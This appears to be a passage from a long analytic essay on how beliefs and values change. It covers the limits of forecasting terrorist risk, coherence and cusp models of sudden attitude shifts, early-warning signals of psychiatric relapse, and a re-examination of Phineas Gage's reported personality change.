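Different assessors often give the same person similar scores. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, found generally good to excellent agreement on the files of 30 convicted terrorists in the Netherlands, though six indicators were unreliable. A useful forecast requires such agreement, but two assessors can agree and both be wrong. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful as checklists for planning support, which seems reasonable because a youth worker can help a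 boy with his anger and his choice of friends without knowing whether he would ever have hurt anyone.

If 1% of radicals eventually attack, researchers running a proper test would have to assess 10,000 of them and follow them for years to observe about a hundred attackers. The police also could not ethically leave the highest scorers alone just to see whether the forecast was right.

### Leaving, and whether the old values return

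Researchers distinguish disengagement (giving up violence) from deradicalization (giving up the beliefs behind it). Hamid and colleagues cite research suggesting that former extremists often disengage but rarely deradicalize. Their own experiment showed a similar pattern on a small scale, as the men became less willing to fight while their values apparently remained sacred. They suggest that programmes should use peers to reduce people's willingness to fight and leave the sacred values alone. McCauley (2020) similarly suggests in *The ABC Model* that trying to change radicals' actions may work better without also trying to change their opinions.

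This is sensible as security policy, because a man who keeps his opinions but stays at home harms nobody. But a quiet life is poor evidence that someone's values have changed back. The FBI arrested Elton Simpson in 2010 on suspicion of planning to join a militant group in Somalia, and a court gave him three years' probation for lying about it. The FBI did not think he was an imminent threat. In May 2015 he and his flatmate attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Texas. According to Klausen, he had spent about a decade almost entirely among people who shared his views.

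Separation from the group may not be enough either. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes the most devoted fighters as bound to one another and to their group by ideals, often sacred ones, that they strongly resist compromising. Under the simple update rule, a recruit's estimate of the value of fighting would not fall just because he had stopped fighting. His values may also show hysteresis, meaning that removing whatever produced them is not enough to undo them.

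Reoffending among violent extremists appears to be uncommon, which is one reason risk assessment tools are hard to test. Some of the people who never reoffend have probably stopped believing in violence, but others may be older, tired, under surveillance or busy with children. To find out whether they returned to the values they held before recruitment, researchers would need to know what those values were, and police files usually begin after recruitment.

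## How a network of connected beliefs can flip as a whole

A militant's beliefs can sustain one another long after he has reason to doubt them. Suppose Tomas, who has joined the group in Syria, believes that his people are under attack, that the group's leaders are honest, that its fighters protect civilians, that his friends there would die for him, and that foreign newspapers lie. If a foreign newspaper reports that the fighters shelled a village, he can dismiss the report because he is sure such newspapers lie, and he is sure of that because leaders he considers honest told him so. One contrary fact therefore changes little. But if he gave up enough of these beliefs, the others would lose their support, and he might reject them all within days.

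Psychologists and philosophers call this kind of mutual support coherence. In their models, each belief strengthens those it fits with and weakens those it conflicts with, until the pattern stops changing. They call this process constraint satisfaction because each link between beliefs is a constraint that the final pattern should satisfy as far as possible.

### ECHO, step by step

The philosopher Paul Thagard wrote ECHO, a computer program that works out which of several competing explanations is the most coherent. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out the principles behind it. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains and with any other hypothesis that helps to explain it, though less so if the explanation needs many assumptions. Analogous explanations also cohere. Contradictory propositions do not cohere, and rival explanations of the same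 fact usually don't either. Observations have some credibility of their own, but ECHO can still reject one that fits badly with everything else.

One of Thagard's examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which some scientists blame on a meteorite and others on a fall in sea level. Both could be true, but scientists treat them as rivals. Suppose there is also a layer of iridium, a metal common in meteorites, that only the meteorite explains. With Thagard's usual settings, ECHO would work like this:

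1. It creates a unit for each hypothesis and each piece of evidence. A unit's activation starts at 0 and can range from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted).
2. It links each hypothesis to the evidence it explains with a strength of 0.04, and links the two rivals with a strength of −0.06.
3. It links both pieces of evidence, also at 0.04, to a special unit whose activation is always 1.
4. In each cycle, it multiplies the activation of each of a unit's neighbours by the strength of the link and adds up the results. If this total, n, is positive, the unit's activation a becomes 0.95a + n(1 − a). If n is negative, it becomes 0.95a + n(a + 1).
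5. It repeats this until the activations settle.

In the first cycle, only the activation of the evidence changes, to 0.04. In the second, the meteorite hypothesis rises to 0.0032 because it explains two pieces of evidence, and the sea-level hypothesis, which explains one, rises to 0.0016. Both keep rising for a while, but the stronger one increasingly suppresses the other. The meteorite hypothesis settles at about 0.51 and the sea-level hypothesis at about −0.17. ECHO therefore rejects the sea-level hypothesis, even though the only evidence linked to it supported it.

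Thagard later extended the program to emotions and called the result HOTCO, short for "hot coherence". Each unit also has a valence between −1 and 1 for how good or bad the thing it represents feels, and valence spreads along the links too. Someone deciding whether to trust Sally might know that her reputation is good but dislike her manner, and a strong enough dislike could outweigh the reputation. *Emotional Gestalts* (Thagard and Nerb, 2003) describes emotional change as a switch from one stable pattern of thoughts and feelings to another. *Mapping Emotional Change in Psychotherapy* (Thagard and Larocque, 2020) uses coherence in the same way to explain how clients' attitudes shift during therapy.

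### Five beliefs that flip together

A simpler model shows how a network can resist change for a long time and then flip all at once. Each of Tomas's five beliefs is +1 if he accepts it and −1 if he rejects it, and every pair is linked with strength 1. The total influence on a belief is the sum of the other four plus h, which represents outside evidence. The value of h is the same for every belief and is negative when events count against the group. A belief flips only when the total influence on it has the opposite sign.

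While Tomas accepts all five, each belief gets 1 from each of the other four:

total = 4 + h

At h = −3.5 the total is 0.5, so he keeps all five beliefs despite strong evidence against them. At h = −4.5 the total is −0.5, and one belief flips, perhaps his trust in the leaders. The next belief now has three beliefs supporting it and one opposing it, so its total is 3 − 1 − 4.5 = −2.5, and it flips too. The totals for the last three are −4.5, −6.5 and −8.5. Each belief flips more easily than the one before, so once the first flips, all five do. Without the links, all five would have flipped as soon as h fell below 0.

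Now suppose that h is close to 0, but Tomas sees the fighters shell a village, and his friends abandon him when he is wounded. These experiences hold two of the beliefs at −1, whatever happens to the rest. Each of the other three has two beliefs for it and two against:

total = 2 − 2 + h = h

They flip as soon as h is even slightly negative.

Reversing the change is much harder. Once all five beliefs are at −1, each total is −4 + h, so h would have to rise above 4 to bring them back. This effect is called hysteresis. If Tomas later heard that his friends had in fact come back for him, he would probably not believe it.

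Physicists describe this behaviour with a single number, the energy of a state, and Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, apply one such formula to beliefs. Energy is low when linked beliefs agree. With evidence included, the energy of the five beliefs is:

E = −(sum of sᵢsⱼ over all ten pairs) − h × (sum of sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if Tomas accepts belief i and −1 if he rejects it. If he accepts all five beliefs, all ten pairs agree and E = −10 − 5h. If he rejects one, six pairs agree and four disagree, so E = −2 − 3h.

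| Beliefs rejected | Energy at h = 0 | Energy at h = −1 | Energy at h = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −5 | 15 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −5 | −17 |
| 5 | −10 | −15 | −35 |

In this model, beliefs flip one at a time, and only if the flip lowers the energy. At h = −1, rejecting all five beliefs would lower the energy from −5 to −15, but Tomas can't do it because rejecting the first one would raise the energy to 1. His old beliefs are an attractor, so if something briefly flipped one of them, its connections to the other four would flip it back. At h = −5, every step down the column lowers the energy, so he ends up rejecting all five.

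The model makes James's idea of a building with weakening supports more precise. As h falls from 0 to −4, the total holding each belief in place falls from 4 to 0, while all five beliefs stay at +1. Tomas could honestly tell an interviewer every month that he still believed everything. But in the model, two shocks in one week are also enough to cause a collapse when the evidence is only slightly negative, so a sudden loss of faith is not evidence in itself that doubts had been building for years.

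The example exaggerates how steady the beliefs would be before they flip. Real beliefs come in degrees, so some would probably weaken noticeably first. The links may also be much weaker than in the example. If each had a strength of 0.1, the beliefs would flip at h = −0.4 and follow the evidence fairly closely.

### Judgments that shifted together

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) tested whether people's judgments shift to become more consistent with one another. They asked students to decide an invented libel case. An investor, Smith, had posted a pessimistic message online about a company, Quest, which went bankrupt soon afterwards and sued him. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which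 it doesn't. The students rated the arguments in unrelated vignettes before they saw the case, and again after giving a verdict.

The 48 students in the main analysis split 26 to 22 in favour of Quest, yet three-quarters of them chose one of the top two of five confidence levels. At first, their opinions on the six points were mostly unrelated to one another or to their eventual verdict. Only two of the 21 correlations were significantly positive, compared with 20 after the verdict. On a scale from −5 to 5, average support for Quest's position rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who ruled for Quest, and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who ruled for Smith.

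Some of the students also rated the arguments while they waited for news of a related case, which they expected to hear before giving a verdict. Nearly all of the shift had already happened by then. Holyoak and Simon conclude that growing coherence helps people reach a decision and doesn't merely justify it afterwards. This is plausible, but the students had said which way they were leaning just before these ratings, so some may already have been defending a decision.

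In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied what students read about Smith's past. When he had a history of manipulating companies, 78% ruled for Quest, compared with 28% when he had a history of honest criticism. The students who read about the dishonest Smith were also more inclined to think his message was false and had ruined the company. The differences on free speech and on the newspaper comparison were not statistically significant on their own, so Simon and colleagues (2004) overstated the result when they later wrote that all the other inferences shifted, even those with no relation to Smith's character. It is also reasonable to doubt a message from someone with a history of dishonesty. Still, a statistical model in which the effect spread through the verdict fitted the answers better than models in which Smith's credibility affected several points directly.

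The students started out close to neutral, so these experiments mostly show how a jumble of opinions becomes a coherent set. Turning one coherent set into its opposite should be harder. Only six students in the first experiment changed sides after stating a leaning. The three who moved from Smith to Quest changed their opinions of the arguments to match, but the three who moved the other way ruled for Smith while still preferring Quest's arguments. Six people are too few to show how often a change of verdict comes with a matching change in other opinions.

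The students also remembered their first ratings as closer to their final views than they really were. Those who ruled for Quest remembered an average starting position of 0.16, but their actual average was −0.10. Converts often do the opposite and exaggerate how much they have changed. Perhaps people without a conversion story are more likely to overlook changes in their opinions.

Simon, Stenstrom and Read extended the experiments to feelings, using the case of a student accused of cheating on an exam. Some participants learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother, which has no bearing on whether she cheated. In Simon and Read's simulation of the case, sympathy for the student led to a more innocent interpretation of the facts, more liking for her and less anger. The activations in the simulated networks correlated at 0.68 with the participants' average ratings.

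### Links estimated from people's answers

In *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change*, Dalege and van der Does (2022) estimated the links between beliefs from the survey answers of 979 Americans who were at least slightly hesitant about the safety of genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Each person answered about twenty questions on one of these topics, four times in about a month. Some questions were moral, such as whether vaccines are good for children, and others were about how many doctors or relatives think vaccines are safe.

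The strength of a link was the correlation between two answers after accounting for all the others. To calculate a person's dissonance, the researchers multiplied the gap between each pair of answers by the strength of the link between them and added up the results. For example, the link between what people thought doctors believed about modified food and what they thought scientists believed had a strength of 0.30. If someone put doctors at 0.8 and scientists at −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, that pair would add 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 to their dissonance.

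People with more dissonance changed their answers more. The correlation was 0.24 within a single session, during which most participants read a message about safety, and 0.13 over the following ten days. Even the larger correlation explains only about 6% of the variation in how much people changed. Using estimated links slightly improved the prediction. Within the session, dissonance predicted average change at 0.22 with the estimated links and at 0.16 with every link set to 1. Over the ten days, the figures were 0.09 and 0.07, a difference that could be due to chance.

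Dissonance did not predict the direction of change. About 38% of participants became more sceptical on average, and those with high dissonance tended to move further towards the side they already favoured. An older experiment that Simon and Read describe suggests that direction is hard to predict because people can restore coherence in more than one way. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and then discovers that Jim wrote some poems Bob loves. Asked how Bob would react, 46% said he would think better of Jim and 29% said he would think worse of the poems.

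Careless answers might explain part of the result. People who answer carelessly will contradict themselves and also answer differently next time, so dissonance would predict change even if it didn't cause any. Dissonance predicted change about equally well in people who read no message, which fits this explanation but also fits the network model. Dissonance was also only weakly related to the discomfort people reported, but the researchers think they worded those questions badly.

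### Choosing the links afterwards

One objection to these models is that they can explain any outcome once it is known. If Tomas had abandoned the group's beliefs when h fell just below −3, a modeller could reproduce this by giving every link a strength of 0.75. If he had never abandoned them, stronger links would explain that as well. Linquist makes a similar complaint in a review of Thagard's book *Hot Thought*. He thinks Thagard got a simulation of the O. J. Simpson trial to end in acquittal simply by increasing the influence of emotion. Holyoak and Simon acknowledge that they assumed the links in their simulation, and that other runs of the same network can produce the opposite verdict.

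Thagard replies, in effect, that ECHO uses the same settings for every example. He chose them after testing most of the major examples a thousand times with different values, and found that the program worked well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. This addresses the choice of settings, but someone still has to decide which propositions to include and what explains what.

A better answer is to predict the outcome before it is known. Holyoak and Simon did this when they changed Smith's past and predicted which way the other judgments would move. Dalege and van der Does estimated the links from people's answers instead of choosing them, but they used all four rounds of answers, including those they were trying to predict. These results are good evidence that beliefs influence one another, but they don't show that anyone can measure a particular person's network well enough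 to say when it will flip.

### When values change too

Tomas could reject all five beliefs without any change in his values. If he went to Syria to protect children, he might leave for the same reason once he had seen the shelling.

Whether a value flips with the beliefs depends on what else supports it. Suppose Tomas has come to value tradition through the movement's religious customs, and this value has a link of 1 to each of the five beliefs. It also has separate support, g, perhaps from his upbringing or the comfort he finds in prayer. After the beliefs flip, the total for tradition is −5 + g. If g is 2, the total is −3, and he stops caring about the customs too. If g is 6, the total is 1, and he keeps the customs even though he no longer believes in the movement. Simon and Read likewise say that strongly held elements are harder to bring into agreement with the others, and in the Australian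 panel the values people cared about most were the most stable.

Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, argue that choosing the right plan often means choosing the most coherent one. According to Holyoak and Simon, this theory allows for people re-evaluating or even rejecting their goals while making a decision. If so, a person could lose a value by thinking, without new rewards to retrain it.

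Byrnes's account of the brain suggests that some wants would change more slowly. Years of rewarding evenings may have taught Tomas to enjoy his comrades' company, and learning that their leaders lied would not erase that enjoyment. Some feelings hardly respond to beliefs. Linquist points out that someone with a snake phobia can know that a snake is harmless and still be terrified, whereas HOTCO would predict calm.

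There is little direct evidence that values flip along with beliefs. Holyoak and Simon cite a study of opinion during the 1991 Gulf War, in which people whose view of Saddam Hussein worsened also tended to become less supportive of pacifism. Pacifism is close to a value, but the study was observational, so the war could have changed both attitudes separately. The Hong Kong converts took on a new religion, but their values changed only modestly.

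A change in moral judgment may not last, either. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people who changed their judgments of moral dilemmas between the first and second surveys were more likely than others to change them again by the third. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with someone. If Tomas condemned the war one week and praised it the next, his answers would have flipped twice, possibly without any change in his values.

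## Tipping points in attitudes, and whether warnings precede them

An attitude is a lasting evaluation of one thing, such as a church, a war or a militant group. It is narrower than a value, and a researcher can ask about it in a single question. The best-known model of sudden attitude change, the cusp model, replaces a network of beliefs like Tomas's with two quantities: how far the available information favours one side, and how much the person cares about the issue. The model also implies that people close to a jump should recover more slowly from small disturbances to their attitude. If so, measuring their attitudes often enough could reveal a jump before it happens.

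### The cusp model

Let x be a person's attitude, positive if they are in favour and negative if they are against. Let b be the balance of information and a the person's involvement. A steady attitude satisfies

x³ − ax − b = 0

Van der Maas (2024), in *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, pictures the attitude as a ball in a landscape, where it rolls to the bottom of a valley and stays there. If a is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and it shifts smoothly as b changes. If a is positive and the information is fairly balanced, there are two valleys with a ridge between them. As the information turns against the ball's side, its valley gets shallower. When the valley disappears, the ball rolls into the other one. This happens where

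27b² = 4a³

With a = 3, the jumps come at b = 2 and b = −2. With a = 0.75, they come at b = 0.25 and b = −0.25. There are no jumps when a is zero or negative.

Suppose Tomas's involvement with the militant group is 3. His old classmate Emil seldom thinks about the war, and his involvement is −3. Both start out with a favourable view of the group, then hear the same bad news about it.

| Information (b) | Emil | Tomas, as the news gets worse | Tomas, as it improves again |
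|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.88 | −1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1 | −0.32 | 1.53 | −1.88 |
| −1.9 | −0.57 | 1.18 | −1.99 |
| −2.1 | −0.62 | −2.01 | −2.01 |

The step from −1.9 to −2.1 moves Emil by 0.05 points and Tomas by more than 3. Emil has been changing his mind all along, while Tomas hardly moves until one more report turns him against the group.

The last column shows hysteresis. Good news brings Emil back along the same path, but Tomas stays hostile until b rises above 2. The two values of b at which Tomas jumps are 4 apart, compared with 0.5 for someone whose involvement is 0.75, so four times the involvement makes the gap eight times as wide.

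A change in involvement can also cause a jump. At b = −1, Tomas still supports the group. If he gradually lost interest, his valley would disappear once a fell below about 1.9, and he would turn against the group without hearing anything new. For people who have balanced information, rising involvement splits the single neutral valley in two, so a group of indifferent people who start to care may end up in opposing camps.

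### What the attitude data show

In *Sudden transitions in attitudes*, van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003) tested the model on large sets of political survey data and found support for it. One set, published by Stouffer and colleagues in 1949, recorded people's attitudes to demobilisation from 0 to 6 and how strongly they felt about their answer from 0 to 5. The answers of people with weak feelings formed a single bell curve. Those of people with strong feelings formed two separate clusters, as the cusp model predicts. When van der Maas fitted the model to the same data, strength of feeling affected a but not b.

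This is good evidence that people who feel strongly tend to take sides, but weak evidence about whether attitudes jump, because the survey recorded each person's attitude only once. People could have drifted into the two camps over years. The direction of causation is also unclear, since someone who has just picked the most extreme answer will probably say they feel strongly. The 2003 study warned that involvement might be correlated with attitude, and called for better measures of involvement and information.

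Repeated surveys can't always distinguish a jump in attitude from a smooth but rapid change, because both can produce exactly the same curve. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to stop changing the information halfway through the shift. The attitude would then stay at its intermediate value if the change was smooth, but keep moving if it was a jump, because a jump has no stable attitude in between.

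Psychologists have done something close to this with perception. In one experiment that van der Maas describes, lights flashing at the corners of a rectangle appeared to move either up and down or from side to side. As the experimenters slowly changed the rectangle's shape, people kept seeing whichever movement they had seen first for longer than the shape alone would predict. No one can raise and lower the evidence for a religion in the same controlled way. Van der Maas acknowledges that most evidence for sudden jumps in attitudes is anecdotal, and that such jumps are very hard to catch in a series of measurements.

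In 1977 the mathematicians Zahler and Sussmann objected in *Nature* that catastrophe models such as the cusp made no testable predictions and that nobody could decide whether data fitted them. *Fitting the cusp catastrophe in R* (Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2009) supplied software that fits the cusp model and compares it with alternatives. This only partly answers the objection, because the usual alternative is a straight line, which is easy to outperform when the data form two clusters. Van der Maas considers the objection largely answered. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) reports that difficulties with fitting and comparing models have limited the cusp's practical use.

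### Attention in place of involvement

The cusp model simply assumes that attitudes have one or two valleys. A later group of models tries to explain why, by treating an attitude as what Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength*, describe as a network of beliefs, feelings and behaviours. They borrow their mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each element is either for or against, and each pattern of elements has an energy E, as in the example of Tomas's five beliefs. The probability of a pattern is proportional to

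exp(−A × E)

where A is attention. Suppose someone has two beliefs about a church, joined by a link of strength 1, so that E is −1 if they agree and 1 if they disagree. At A = 0.1 they agree 55% of the time, little better than chance. At A = 2 they agree 98% of the time. Thinking about an issue can therefore make an attitude more consistent and more extreme even if the person learns nothing.

If every element is linked equally to every other, the average attitude in a large network behaves approximately like the cusp, with attention as the parameter a and outside information as b. Simulations suggest the same for less uniform networks. The main difference is timing, since attention can change within seconds, while involvement takes weeks or months. In one version, links also strengthen when elements repeatedly agree, so someone who has thought about her faith every day for years would stay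 firm through a month when she was too busy to think about it.

The models also suggest how persuasion can backfire. In van der Maas's simulations of people talking to one another, a few activists join a population of conservatives who care little about the issue. The activists' arguments shift the balance of information, but they also make people pay attention, and some conservatives harden against the activists before the information has shifted enough to persuade them. A family that argues with a new recruit every evening might harden the recruit in the same way. The result depends on the simulation's settings, and van der Maas says it needs further study.

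A more serious problem is that the standard model cannot represent people who are both involved and neutral, such as a good judge. To fix this, Van der Maas suggests letting each element also take a neutral value, which can produce a third valley in the middle. Researchers also disagree about what *a* should represent. *Minority persistence in agent based model using information and emotional arousal* (Sobkowicz, 2013) uses emotional arousal, and other candidates include importance and interest.

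This uncertainty makes forecasting difficult. If a researcher knew only that Tomas's involvement was between 2.5 and 3.5, his jump could come anywhere between b = −1.5 and b = −2.5. No existing scale measures either quantity that precisely.

### Slower recovery before a jump

Researchers looking for early warnings try to avoid this problem by watching how quickly a person recovers from small disturbances. As a valley gets shallower, its sides become less steep, so a nudged ball takes longer to roll back, an effect called critical slowing down. In the cusp model the speed of recovery is 3x² − a, which for Tomas is 6 when the information is balanced. At b = −1.9 it is 1.16, so he takes about five times as long to get over a small upset, and at b = −1.99 he takes about seventeen times as long.

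When recovery slows, disturbances pile up, so the variance of repeated measurements rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the correlation between consecutive measurements, called the autocorrelation. If Tomas rated the group at short, regular intervals, the autocorrelation of his ratings might rise from 0.22 at b = 0 to 0.75 at b = −1.9. His average rating would fall only from 1.73 to 1.18, and he would still call himself a supporter.

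The attraction of this method is that it does not require anyone to know a, b or the cause of the coming change.

### Warnings in patients

Most of the human evidence comes from depression, where relapses are common enough to study. *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (Cramer et al., 2016) models depression as a cusp, with stress as b and the strength of the connections between symptoms as a. In a person with strong connections, marital trouble could set off an episode that doesn't end when the marriage recovers.

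Early results were encouraging. Van de Leemput and colleagues (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning*, found patterns in people's recorded emotions that supported the idea of tipping points into and out of depression. A much-cited study then followed one man for 239 days while he came off antidepressants. He rated his mood up to ten times a day, and neither he nor the researchers knew when his dose was reduced. His depression returned abruptly after about eighteen weeks, and his emotions had seemed to give warning of the relapse.

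Larger studies have been less encouraging. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) collects those that tracked individuals over time. In the table, a hit is a warning before a real change, and a false alarm is a warning in someone who did not change. The ranges come from analysing the same data in different ways.

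| People | Sudden changes | Hits, autocorrelation | False alarms, autocorrelation | Hits, variance | False alarms, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk of mental illness | 26 | 24–30% | 24–30% | 30–38% | 33–40% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 15 | 25–36% | 16–25% | 15–38% | 28–33% |
| 37 adults coming off antidepressants | 19 | 37–42% | 6–22% | 26–37% | 6–11% |
| 41 adults starting therapy for depression | 9 | 44% | 27% | 11% | 12% |

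Among the young adults, warnings did not help predict who would change, because they were about as common in people who stayed the same as in those who changed. Another study found no warning before any of 22 relapses.

The best results come from *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025), in which people coming off antidepressants answered questions five times a day for four months. Those who relapsed showed more than three times as many warning signals as those who stayed well. This is evidence that slowing down precedes some relapses, though most relapses occurred without a warning signal.

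Measuring more emotions makes a warning more likely but less informative. In the therapy study, *Detecting Impending Symptom Transitions Using Early-Warning Signals*, the autocorrelation of at least one emotion rose in 89% of the patients who suddenly improved (eight correct warnings), but also in 62.5% of the others (twenty false warnings). Of the patients with a warning, 29% suddenly improved, compared with 22% of the whole group.

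Bos, Schreuder and colleagues (2022) had a similar difficulty in *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder*. Every transition followed a warning signal in at least one of the 17 feelings and symptoms they tracked, but patients who had no transition showed nearly as many signals. Rising autocorrelation increased the estimated chance of a manic episode from 32% to 48%, but its absence barely lowered the chance below 32%. In the four patients who had two transitions, the feelings that showed a signal before the first often showed none before the second.

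In all these tests, the researchers also knew beforehand who had changed and when, and looked for signals in the period before the change. Someone monitoring patients day by day wouldn't know this and would have to test repeatedly, which would raise more false alarms.

Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, argue that the studies have not tested the theory properly. According to the theory, a signal should appear only in a person who starts from a stable level, only shortly before the change, and only in the variables that are about to change. Cui and colleagues found no clinical study that looked for the signal and the jump in the same variable. When the man came off antidepressants, his symptom scores jumped, but the momentary emotions that supposedly gave the warning did not.

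This criticism is fair, and it weakens both the encouraging and the disappointing results. But Helmich and colleagues point out that if researchers can always blame a missing warning signal on the wrong variable or the wrong kind of change, the hypothesis becomes almost impossible to refute.

A simpler method seems to work better. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* checked whether formerly depressed people became more restless than usual for them. The method caught around 70% of relapses, with false alarms in 26% of the people who stayed well. In about two-thirds of the people whose restlessness rose before a relapse, the increase was detectable more than a month ahead. So at least some relapses that seem sudden begin with an ordinary, gradual change in feeling that a questionnaire about the core symptoms of depression would miss.

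### Jumps without a warning

Slowing down occurs only if the valley gets shallower before the ball leaves it. Suppose the information is at b = −1, where Tomas's attitude is 1.53 and the ridge is at 0.35. If a friend's death briefly pushed his attitude below 0.35, he would end up at −1.88 even though a and b had not changed. Until then, he would have recovered from small upsets at his usual speed. A run of smaller misfortunes could carry him over the ridge in the same way. Van der Maas notes that when there is a lot of such noise, jumps come earlier and hysteresis may be weak or absent.

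*Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) simulated both kinds of jump, from random noise and from a single strong push, and none of its four warning signals was reliable for either. Titus and Gelbaum (2019) showed in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* that variance and autocorrelation fall, rather than rise, if a valley becomes narrower and steeper before a jump. Warnings are unreliable outside psychology too. Helmich and colleagues cite an analysis of 126 ecosystems in which signals preceded only 13% of the transitions, and a 2019 study of epilepsy was titled *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*.

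Many of the value changes people report follow a shock or a chance meeting, so they may happen without warning signs. Van der Maas, in *Cascading transitions in psych-social systems*, counts radicalization among the tipping points that researchers cannot yet predict, partly because they lack mathematical models that explain it.

Testing for warnings before a conversion would be much harder than testing for them before a relapse into depression. The depression studies needed around 500 answers from each person, and someone asked five times a day how much tradition matters to her will probably repeat the same answer. Conversions are also rare, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones, as they do in tests for future attackers. Suppose a signal detected 40% of conversions and gave false alarms for only 14% of other people, which is about as good as the best results for depression. At the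 conversion rate in the Dutch panel, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

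## Frontal injury and Phineas Gage: lost values or lost control

Doctors can sometimes date a brain injury to the minute, which is hard to do with a conversion. Phineas Gage suffered the most famous such injury at about half past four on the afternoon of 13 September 1848, near Cavendish, Vermont. Gage, the 25-year-old foreman of a gang blasting rock for a railway, was packing gunpowder into a hole with an iron rod over a metre long. The rod struck a spark, and the explosion drove it in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. He was talking again within minutes, and he rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart.

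Many psychologists have since described Gage as a responsible man whom the injury made coarse and unreliable. Even if they are right, the injury could have done this in two ways. He may have stopped caring about his work and other people's feelings, which would be a change of values. Or he may have cared as much as ever but lost the ability to act accordingly, like Marta when she spends her money on payday and regrets it by the weekend.

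### What Gage's doctor recorded

Nearly all the evidence about Gage's mind comes from John Harlow, the local doctor who treated him. Harlow published his notes on the first ten weeks in *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head* in December 1848. Four weeks after the accident, Gage's memory was as good as ever, but he misjudged sizes and sums of money, and would not have taken $1,000 for a few pebbles. Nine days later he was "very childish". In mid-November his friends could not stop him from going out in the cold without an overcoat. Harlow saved his other observations about Gage's mind for a later paper.

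That paper, Harlow's *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, appeared twenty years later, after Gage's death. It described how Gage had seemed in April 1849. His employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but they would not take him back. He was fitful, sometimes grossly profane, and impatient of any advice that conflicted with his desires. He made many plans and dropped each one as soon as another looked better. His friends said he was "no longer Gage".

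Gage's friends may have meant that remark mainly as a comment on his judgment and persistence, though people usually take it as a verdict on his whole character. Harlow introduces it with the words "In this regard", straight after a sentence about how shrewd Gage had been and how persistently he had carried out his plans. Losing the ability to finish a plan is closer to losing self-control than to changing values. Harlow also learned from Gage's mother that he had become very fond of children, horses and dogs, and that he entertained his nephews and nieces with invented adventures. None of this suggests he had stopped caring about the people close to him.

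Harlow did not record how long the changes lasted. His 1868 paper includes a note for 15 October 1848 that describes Gage as capricious, obstinate and unwilling to accept restraint. The note is missing from his first report. It may be genuine, because Harlow had said he was leaving much out of that report, but he may have reworded old notes to fit what he later believed.

Henry Bigelow, a professor of surgery at Harvard and the only other doctor to examine Gage and publish his findings, disagreed. He observed Gage in Boston for several weeks, about sixteen months after the accident, and judged him "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind" in *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar*. According to Slate's *From a virtuous foreman to a sociopathic drifter*, Bigelow probably tested only Gage's senses and movements, as doctors usually did then.

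Both men may also have seen what they expected. Schleim (2022) points out in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* that Harlow was inclined towards phrenology, which assigned each mental trait its own part of the brain, while Bigelow opposed such theories. Barker (1995) found in *Phineas among the phrenologists* that until 1868 most people who knew of the case agreed with Bigelow that Gage's mind was intact.

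### Driving a coach in Chile

Gage held steady jobs for most of his remaining years. *Phineas Gage* (Macmillan, 2008), a historian's account of the case, traces his later life. He exhibited himself in New York and New England for a while, then worked for about eighteen months for the owner of a stable and coach line in New Hampshire. A man who planned to start a coach line in Chile then took him there as a driver. Harlow dated the departure to 1852, but a note apparently in Gage's handwriting suggests he was still in the United States in August 1854. He left Chile in 1859, so he spent between five and seven years there.

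Malcolm Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena have tried to work out what the job required. Macmillan's University of Akron web page, *Psychosocial Adaptation*, describes an 1860 advertisement for the route Gage is thought to have driven. The coach left Valparaíso at four in the morning and took thirteen hours to cover the 110 miles to Santiago. Before leaving, the driver would have had to check the horses, load the luggage and collect the fares. Harlow wrote that Gage often drove six horses. A man who insulted his passengers and abandoned every plan would probably not have kept this job for years.

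Lena also found a statement by Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859 and knew Gage well. Trevitt said that Gage was in good health, "with no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". This is the most direct evidence of a recovery, but it is only one sentence, recorded by another doctor, and Trevitt had not known Gage before the accident. Bigelow had not known him then either, and had found nothing wrong less than a year after the visit Harlow described. Gage's long employment as a driver is more convincing than either doctor's opinion, because a driver's faults affect his employer.

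Harlow reported that Gage kept changing jobs and found something wrong with every place. This remark has misled later writers because it describes only the last few months of Gage's life, from when he began to have epileptic seizures in February 1860 until his death that May.

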